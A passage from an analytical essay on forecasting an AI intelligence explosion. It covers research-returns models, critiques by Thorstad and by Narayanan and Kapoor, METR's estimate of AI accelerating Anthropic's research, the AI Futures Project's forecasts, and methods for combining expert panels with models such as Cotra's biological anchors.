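With r at 1.2, the equation makes software infinitely good after about five years. That can't happen, so something outside the equation has to stop the growth. With r at 0.8, progress keeps slowing, but software still improves a thousandfold in under six years. The two cases are hard to tell apart at first. An observer who had timed two doublings would have to distinguish 3.7 months from 4.4, and measures of software progress are much less exact than that.

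The equation also provides an answer to a question that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) attributes to the computer scientist Toby Walsh: why should anything special happen when machines reach human level? In the model, the important change comes when machines can do the research, because only then does research effort begin to grow with the software. This can happen gradually, and AI that does a third of the work already provides some of the feedback.

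### What is known about r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The resulting ranges include values both below and above 1. For linear programming, a widely used method of finding the best plan under constraints, Ege Erdil and colleagues' 90% range runs from 0.82 to 2.42. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. All these estimates are based on research done by humans, on the assumption that AI researchers will run into diminishing returns in the same way.

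Their model has other uncertain inputs, including how much AI speeds up research once it fully takes over, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Forethought summarises their results as a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years. These probabilities depend on judgements about the inputs, so they are no more reliable than the range for r. The outcomes are also much milder than Bostrom's example, although three years of recent AI progress in one year would still be dramatic.

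Research effort also includes more than thinking. AI developers test ideas by running experiments, which need chips, and a software explosion by definition has to make do with roughly the chips that exist. Suppose research effort depends on both the number of AI researchers and the computing power for experiments, with weights a and 1 − a:

R = (AI researchers)^a × (computing power for experiments)^(1−a)

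If computing power is fixed, doubling S raises R by a factor of only 2^a, and growth speeds up only if a × r is greater than 1. With r at 1.2, that requires a to be above 0.83. If experiments have a weight of 0.3, a is 0.7 and a × r is 0.84, so growth slows down.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) think developers could work around both this bottleneck and the months it takes to train a new AI system from scratch. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for training runs and experiments, so a given chip can test more ideas as software improves. If the number of experiments rises in proportion to S, the original condition applies again. This argument seems right for small experiments, but it is less convincing for ideas that work on small systems and fail on large ones, because developers have to test those at full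 size, which keeps growing.

### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad grants that machines may reach roughly human intelligence. He disputes only the growth assumptions behind the claim that self-improvement will carry AI several orders of magnitude past people, through a long period of exponential or faster growth. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher, and Tom Davidson of Forethought replied in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They distinguish that strong claim from a weaker claim that progress will be rapid but limited once AI can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weaker claim is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend.

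Thorstad first argues that growth like this is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence, and that without such evidence we should give the hypothesis a low probability. The weak version needs less evidence because it is a more modest claim. Some defenders also deny that accelerating growth is extraordinary, since the world economy has sped up before, but that reply depends on the disputed choice of reference class for economic growth.

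Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones are gone. Drug companies won more than forty approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept Moore's law going by putting in far more labour and capital as their research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad stresses that replacing human researchers with machines won't remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problem itself.

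That is correct, but β already represents the difficulty, and the outcome depends on how large β is relative to λ. Thorstad's chip figures suggest that it is small. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, and sustaining that steady pace took about eighteen times the research effort, or just over four doublings. When growth is steady, the extra effort offsets the extra difficulty, so r is the number of capacity doublings divided by the number of effort doublings, or about 5 here. Moore's law, his main example of diminishing returns within computing, would therefore have comfortably met the condition for runaway growth if research effort had risen in proportion to chip capacity. Effort rose more slowly because people were doing the research. This shows only that a steep fall in research productivity is compatible with an explosion, and r may be lower for AI software.

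Thorstad then argues that one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Eth and Davidson's workarounds are one answer. A simpler one is that a tenfold speedup would be enough for the weak version, since it would mean a decade of progress in a year. Thorstad's argument is a good reason to doubt Bostrom's growth to infinity in 18 months, but it gives little reason to expect progress to continue at its current pace.

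The fourth objection is that AI progress will run into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, packing them closer together produces too much heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. A software explosion wouldn't require any of this to change, but it would have to stop once the software was about as good as existing chips allow. Forethought expects the feedback from better chip designs and from more chip production to run into physical limits too, but further off. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the usual outcome in finite systems as an S-shaped curve, with growth slowing long before it could become infinite. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers whether intelligence itself has an upper bound. Almost everyone agrees that the curve must flatten. The important question for anyone living through it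 is whether that happens just above human ability or far beyond it, and nobody knows the answer.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than its inputs. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

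The result depends heavily on the measure, as Walsh also noted. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a player's rating rises steadily, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad invited defenders to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially for a long time. METR's time horizons, first published a year after his article, have grown exponentially on software tasks, though not yet for long.

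Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's own model has a related weakness, because they assume that doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers, with each as useful as the last. One critic objected that identical copies would lack the different ideas and training that separate human researchers bring. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies can retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker candidates. The critic conceded that the first few copies would be worth having but expected each further copy to add less, because a company staffed entirely by copies of one excellent engineer would share all that engineer's blind spots. This dispute is about the value of λ in the equation, which nobody has yet measured for large teams of AI researchers.

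Thorstad succeeds against the strong version as Chalmers and Bostrom defended it, since neither showed that growth would last through many rounds of improvement. Even a sympathetic talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable. Thorstad's objections have much less force against the prediction of a few years of very fast progress, which is the version forecasters now argue about.

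### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of products that use them and the spread of those products through the economy, and argue that fast progress in methods doesn't remove the limits on product development and adoption. For example, factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains took decades because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

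They also doubt that intelligence is the right thing to plot, because in their view what matters for the world is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People already get most of their power from tools and institutions, which will increasingly include AI. In many tasks, they expect little room to do better than trained people with good tools. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. The superforecasters who expect AI to match them by 2028 do not quite contradict this prediction, since AI could match them without outperforming them.

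Narayanan and Kapoor's view has so far held up well for the economy, but it is weaker for AI research. A company that builds a better research assistant can use it the same day, on its own computers, without waiting for customers, regulators or new buildings. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore little evidence about how fast AI will improve AI. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about how likely it is to arrive soon.

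### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built the most detailed public model of AI improving AI. It simulates AI automating coding, then "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run), and then the faster progress that follows. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

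The model originally took the date of that first milestone from time horizons. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI once uplift reached 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

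The starting figure is very uncertain. A METR trial found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, who may be biased the other way, reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also combined the methods with their own judgement:

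| Forecaster | 10% chance of automated coding by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people built the model together and share nearly all their evidence, yet their 90% dates are forty years apart. Most of the spread comes from judgements about parameters that nobody can measure well.

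### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR's staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research there. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the estimates, which all compare recent progress with the earlier rate.

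| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR gives two possible reasons why Anthropic seems to have sped up more than the field. Its earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, since computing power for training had not grown fast enough to explain it. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

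That is a bigger change than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. With λ at 0.6, research effort would have to rise to about 2.4 times its original level to make progress 1.7 times as fast, and higher still if experiments are a bottleneck. The AI Futures Project put this acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the scenario's measurable predictions had been running behind schedule.

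Less than three months earlier, the project's own model gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding progress up by 1.7 times or more in November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. In 2025, the group had moved its dates later, partly because it expected smaller speed-ups before full automation, and METR's estimate contradicts that expectation. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to make new forecasts of when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

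| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that reach 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

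All the forecasters concluded that this AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

The agreement between methods is weaker support than it looks, because they draw largely on data from one company and several use the same index. The February 2027 date is the least reliable, because it depends on a filter that keeps fewer than one simulation in 25. The simulations that remain have unusual settings, and the fact that so few pass may mean that the model has the wrong structure. When the group also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later.

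Lifland and colleagues are open about much of this. They published quickly because they thought the subject urgent, warned of possible modelling errors, and investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. They also suspect that employees overstate how much AI helps them. But their largest source was METR's heavily redacted report. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

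### How sceptics responded

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Markus Brinsa objects that the public received a verdict without the evidence for it. He also contrasts Anthropic's public and private wording. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report put the central estimate just under 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic said it removed information that could help competitors. That is a reasonable motive, but outsiders can't check the result the way other laboratories checked cold fusion.

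Another objection is that the public data may not show acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusion, but he grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. A single jump may not be repeated, and it might reflect a larger model more than faster research. The unreleased models make that reading less plausible, but outsiders can't test them.

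The tests mostly have clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but is unsure how well it applies to messier work. Thomas Kwa examines how the non-coding parts of research limit the gain from faster coding, in an analysis that some METR staff disagree with. If programmers spend half their time on other work, and every piece of code needs its share of that work, even instant coding can only double their output. A team may also test many more product ideas and find good ones no more often than before.

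These doubts concern the size of the speed-up. A single measurement of 1.7 also can't show whether the speed-up will keep growing. METR's figure reflects a rise in R, which happens when AI takes over part of the research. Runaway growth also requires r to be above 1, and a one-off rise in R would look much the same if r were 0.8. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence about r, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

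Many forecasters moved their dates anyway. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher whom the AI Futures Project consults, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone was surprised, since Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a document published with one of its models six weeks earlier. He thinks the new forecasts partly correct an earlier failure to believe what the companies were saying, and that some people have now overcorrected. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

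A year should be enough to score the forecast for 2027, if someone decides how to score it. The definition depends on which of two research teams a company would prefer, and no company is likely to face that choice.

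## Ways of combining the two, and what the combination says

A government deciding this year how much to spend on AI safety must act before it knows whether the forecasts for 2027 are right. Suppose its expert panel gives some event a 10% chance and a model gives it 60%. The government could start from one figure and adjust it, pool the two by a fixed rule, weight the model by the chance that it is right, or build a new model that takes inputs from both.

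### One panel, one model, several answers

Adjusting means starting from one figure and treating the other as evidence. For Kahneman's textbook team, the starting point was the record of other teams. The government could start from the panel's 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the model's arguments are three times as likely to look this convincing when the event will happen as when it won't, the odds become 3 to 9, a chance of 25%.

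Pooling treats the two figures alike. Their simple average is 35%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The panel's odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and the model's are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The square root of their product is 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 0.41/1.41, or 29%.

To weight the model, the government has to decide how far it trusts the model and what it would believe if the model were wrong. With 30% trust, and the panel's figure as the fallback:

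0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%

Trusting the model 50% gives 35% again, so anyone who takes the plain average is treating the model as equally likely to be right or wrong.

The choice of pooling rule matters more when the forecasts are extreme. Suppose one engineer says a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another says one in a trillion. The average is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds is about one in a million. Someone who doesn't know which engineer is competent should stay off the bridge. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging in a similar case, where one expert says 1% and another 10%. The average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%.

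Sevilla (2021), in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, recommends the plain average for models whose assumptions can't all be true, and the geometric mean of the odds for people who have each considered all the evidence they know. One reason is that the geometric mean gives the same answer whether forecasts are pooled before or after new evidence arrives. For example, pooling the panel's 10% and the model's 60% this way gives 29%, which rises to 62% if new evidence multiplies the odds by four. If the evidence arrives before pooling, the two forecasts rise to 31% and 86%, and pooling them also gives 62%. With the plain average, the result is 68% if the forecasts are pooled before the evidence and 58% if they are pooled after it.

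Sevilla adds that the weights given to forecasts matter much more than the rule for combining them. He cites a commenter called Simon M, who analysed 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Switching from the plain average to the geometric mean of the odds improved the Brier score from 0.138 to 0.130. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved it further, to 0.116.

### Using several reference classes

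The panel's 10% may itself depend on which past cases the experts had in mind. Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) recommends using several reference classes, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result with an inside view. For example, someone choosing a restaurant might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own experience of the cuisine, but ignore the result if they have just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour.

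A sensible answer to Yudkowsky's "reference class tennis" is to give some weight to each of failed prophecies, growth transitions, ordinary technologies and AI researchers' past promises, rather than picking one. Muehlhauser also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others. The weights are still a matter of judgement, so two people using the same four classes can reach very different forecasts.

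Muehlhauser's example of a good inside view is the speed of individual computer processors. It had risen for decades, so a trend line implied further increases, but engineers who understood how chips lose heat could see trouble coming around 2005. The rise stalled in 2004. When a reader asked whether anyone had predicted this, a researcher working for Muehlhauser checked the chip industry's published roadmaps. They had named the obstacles and dated them quite accurately, but he found nobody who had predicted that speeds would stall. The roadmaps of 2001 to 2005 still listed speeds that proved much too high, though they described these as targets, not predictions. The inside view had identified a serious risk to the trend, which was a good reason to be less confident that the trend would continue, but not to forecast a precise date for its end.

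The formula with 30% trust assumes that either the model or the fallback is right. According to a commenter on Muehlhauser's essay, Monteith and colleagues (2011) found in tests that averaging models on this assumption did worse than a method that allowed a mixture of models to be right. AI forecasts probably need such mixtures, since a model of computing power and a model of economic growth may each describe part of what happens.

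### Starting from sixty-four years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, works out a starting probability for AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI.

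He begins with a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats each year as a trial with an unknown chance of success. After n failures, the rule gives the next trial a chance of 1/(n + 2). After 64 failed years, the rule implies about a 20% chance of AGI in the next 16 years. But it also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is absurd for a problem this hard.

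Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a chance of 1 in X. In the simplest version of his model, after n failed years:

chance of AGI within T more years = T / (X + n + T − 1)

With X at 300, n at 64 and T at 16, the chance by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. He chose X by asking how often serious scientific fields succeed in building the ambitious technologies they attempt, and how often a new technology transforms work and society. He thought any X from 100 to 1,000 was reasonable, which gives chances from about 9% down to about 1%.

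The result also depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, the central estimate is 8%. If it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest systems, the estimate is 15%. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many more trials. Davidson gave these three versions 30% each and the possibility that AGI can't be built 10%:

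0.3 × (4% + 8% + 15%) + 0.1 × 0% ≈ 8%

His full calculation also allows for the possibility that AI research started in earnest only in 2000, and gives more weight to the versions under which the failures to date were less surprising. It also gives a probability of about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

The model usefully shows that the long wait for AGI proves little. Someone could put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% only if they had expected, before AI research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. But the simplest version looks odd now because it ignores the extraordinary progress of the last six years. It counts them only as six more years without AGI, so its estimate for 2036 has fallen from 4% to 10/379, or under 3%.

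Davidson meant his 8% estimate as a starting point, to be revised in light of evidence. Raising it to 50% would require evidence that is 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies roughly a 20% chance by 2039. If we ignore the three extra years, going from 8% to 20% requires a factor of only about 3, and progress since 2021 could easily provide evidence that strong.

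### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known forecast that combines both methods in one model. It estimates when someone could afford enough computing power to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution.

The model first estimates how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. One comparison uses the computation that a brain performs from birth to the age of 32. Another uses all the computation performed by nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. For estimates between these extremes, she assumed a system about as powerful as a brain and calculated how much training it would need. The amount depends on the "horizon", roughly how long it takes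 to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. Epoch AI lists her central estimates and the weight she gave each.

| Anchor | Arithmetic operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
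| Brain-sized network, horizon of days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. She capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output, based on past projects such as the Manhattan Project. The trends and the cap are outside views, while the anchors come from a theory of what intelligence requires. Together they gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

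One input, the rate of algorithmic progress, was badly wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient. Her forecasts of spending and prices were fairly close. Effective computing power, which counts both more computation and better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

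A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, and Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor requires 300 billion times as many. Effective computing power would cover that gap by about 2041 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, or by about 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later, around 2050, because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and gave weight to more demanding anchors. John Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's extended version of the model, which includes AI speeding up its own development, and got a date of about 2030.

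Cotra had admitted spending less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could optimise directly for the image test. That adjustment made the forecast less accurate, since progress turned out to be faster on harder tasks. Adjusting a trend forecast for the special features of a case can therefore make it worse as well as better.

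The corrected date is still a forecast. Observers can score the growth figures, but the anchors remain untested because no one has built a system that changed the world as much as the industrial revolution. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the anchors' success so far may be luck, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. It also quotes Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs like algorithmic progress. With ranges, it would have given more weight to early dates.

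Some of the model's admirers didn't want to combine it with other forecasts. One reader, who reviewed it in a comment on Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, compared it to a climate model and objected to averaging its date with one from economic growth. The reader thought people should put everything they know into the model and adjust its result for whatever they can't include. This avoids giving a crude forecast the same weight as a careful one, but one bad input can throw off the whole forecast. On GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky calls this style "sequence thinking", in which a person breaks a question into steps, makes a best guess at each and accepts whatever follows. His alternative, "cluster thinking", limits how far any one line of argument can move the conclusion.

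Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament seem to have put little trust in Cotra's model. When Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put some of the superforecasters' forecasts into the model, leaving Cotra's anchors unchanged, it gave about a 35% chance that the computation needed to train transformative AI would be affordable by 2070. Asked directly, the superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by then. Affordable computation and explosive growth are different events, so the gap isn't simply an inconsistency. But if both figures had been for the same event, and the superforecasters had thought it impossible unless the model was right, 3.8% would have implied about 11% trust in the model (3.8/35).

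### Letting track records change the weights

Bayes' theorem also provides a rule for shifting weight between forecasters. After each result, the rule multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If Anna gave it 20% and Boris gave it 10%, Anna's weight doubles relative to Boris's.

On the four AI questions that had resolved by 2025, experts had assigned the actual outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters had.

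| Outcome | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|
| QuALITY score | 2.2 |
| MATH score | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 3.5 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 3.7 |
| **All four multiplied** | **about 65** |

Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would now favour the experts by 65 to 1. But multiplying the ratios is correct only if the outcomes were independent for each group, and all four reflected the same rapid improvement in language models. Whether a forecaster had foreseen that one development would have determined how well they did on every question.

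If the four results amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 2.8, the geometric mean of the four. If the experts' advantage on one question was partly independent of the others, the ratio might be 4 or 5. A ratio of 3 to 1 seems a reasonable guess, and it gives the experts 75% of the weight.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports forecasts of whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists, a related question that resolves in 2030. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Equal weights give 5%, weights of 3 to 1 in the experts' favor give 7%, and even the exaggerated ratio of 65 to 1 gives just under 9%. No weighting can move the average past the experts' own forecast, so changing the weights won't help if both groups have made the same mistake again.

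Experts also shouldn't get extra weight on every subject, since they did worse than superforecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture. The four AI results are evidence about forecasting AI's abilities over a few years, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI would cause explosive growth, because a forecaster who is right about test scores can still be wrong about factories.

People can also learn from the direction of their own mistakes. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both researchers at Epoch AI, discussed how their views had changed. Erdil recalled that before he knew much about AI, he might have expected economic growth of 30% a year to be about 200 years away, because he was relying on an outside view. By 2023 he thought AI able to do any remote job was 40 years away, and he later shortened that to 30. Barnett asked why someone who keeps revising in one direction shouldn't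 make a bigger revision at once. Erdil answered that he hadn't made enough revisions to infer a bias. That is fair, but repeated revisions in one direction are a reason to check for a fixed assumption behind them. In 2023 Erdil had expected leading AI companies to need about ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion, because he assumed their growth would slow as they got bigger. Anthropic passed $30 billion within three years.

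### Counting the same evidence twice

One objection to combining the forecasts is that the panel has probably read about the model. If the panel's 10% already includes some trust in the model, pooling the two forecasts counts the model twice.

Suppose the panel would have said 5% without the model, and raised its estimate to 10% by giving the model about 9% of the weight (0.09 × 60% + 0.91 × 5% ≈ 10%). A government with 30% trust in the model should then fall back on 5%, the panel's view if the model is wrong, instead of 10%:

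0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5% = 21.5%

The double counting had raised the answer to 25%, but a modest change in trust has a larger effect. At 40% trust, the corrected calculation gives 27%.

Double counting is much more harmful when people treat agreement as extra evidence than when they average the forecasts. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each reaches 80%. If they relied on separate evidence, each one's evidence multiplied the odds by 4, and together the evidence multiplies them by 16, which gives 94%. If they read the same report, the answer is still 80%. A plain average gives 80% in both cases, so it can't produce false confidence from shared evidence, but it misses the extra support when the evidence is separate.

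Some forecasters push a pooled probability further towards 0% or 100% to recover that support. Sevilla at first recommended this only where a group's past forecasts had been too close to 50%, but later tentatively recommended it as a default. It would still be a bad idea for the AI Futures Project's five dates for a superhuman AI researcher, which rely largely on data from one company.

The practical remedy is to collect the panel's forecasts before showing it the model, and to ask both the panel and the model's builders what evidence they used. In the 2022 tournament, people forecast alone before any discussion, which is part of this remedy. These steps can't remove the influence of evidence that experts already share, such as the product launches they have all watched. But the objection is a reason to combine forecasts more carefully. Using only the panel wouldn't avoid the problem, because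 its members have also read the same papers and one another's opinions.

### Four claims inside one forecast

A singularity forecast contains several claims, and the evidence for them is very different, so combining expert consensus with inside-view reasoning works better one claim at a time.

| Claim | Most useful evidence | Do expert opinion and models agree? |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving on trend | Trend models, checked against experts' short-range forecasts | Mostly on direction, less on speed |
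| AI automates AI research | Inside views, with data from AI companies | They agree that it's possible but differ on the date |
| The feedback is strong enough for an explosion | Models of research, with uncertain inputs | No: models allow either answer and experts are divided |
| The wider economy follows | Economic history, economists' forecasts and growth models | No: they differ enormously |

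On the first claim, the outside view is strong but depends on which part of the trend a forecaster extends. In January 2026, the best AI had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours (Planned Obsolescence, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The doubling time since 2019, about seven months, implied 16 hours by then. The doubling time since 2024, about four months, implied 43 hours, and the rate in 2025 alone implied 54 hours.

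By February a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. In November METR measured up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks. Because the tasks are harder, the result isn't a fair test of either forecast, and it remains unclear whether she raised her guess too far. Experts and trend models both predict rapid progress, and a forecaster can reasonably rely mostly on the trend for the next year or two.

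The automation of AI research has no close precedent, so Davidson's frequencies give only a weak starting point. Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI company could lose all its human technical staff and progress would slow by only 25%. She wrote that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend that ruled out this happening soon. Lifland and colleagues later used evidence from inside Anthropic and expected a similar milestone in 2027. A cautious forecaster should move a long way towards inside-view forecasts like these, because the people who build AI can see automation happening, but should also keep a good deal of probability on later dates, because so much of the evidence is secret.

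The strength of the feedback depends on whether research returns fall slowly enough for progress to keep accelerating. Pooling forecasts can do little to settle this, because an average of estimates above and below that threshold isn't evidence that the truth lies near it, and no panel has practice at forecasting how fast returns fall. Better measurements of returns would help more than a better pooling rule.

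The widest disagreement is about the economy. Even if AI could do everything as well as people and ran cheaply, Barnett was only 70% to 80% sure that economic growth would exceed 30% a year. Economists in the 2026 survey expected growth of 3.5% a year in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most tasks. Erdil was cautious because he thought the economy depends less on brilliant mathematics than on ordinary abilities such as carrying out plans and adapting when they go wrong. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also counts AI's difficulty in running a business among the year's main evidence, alongside the rapid growth in AI revenue.

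To combine the four claims, a forecaster multiplies their probabilities, with each one conditional on the claims before it. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that the trend continues for five years, and a 70% chance that AI would then automate AI research. For the feedback, they use Forethought's 60% chance of more than three years' progress in less than one. For the economy, they use 75%, the middle of Barnett's range:

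0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.75 ≈ 28%

If the person instead sides with the sceptical economists and gives the last claim 10%, the total falls to about 4%. The chance of a burst of AI progress, with or without explosive economic growth, is 38% in both cases. Two people can therefore agree about AI research and still give very different odds of a singularity in Nordhaus's sense. Monthly forecasts of AI test scores won't settle that disagreement, because both people expect the same scores.
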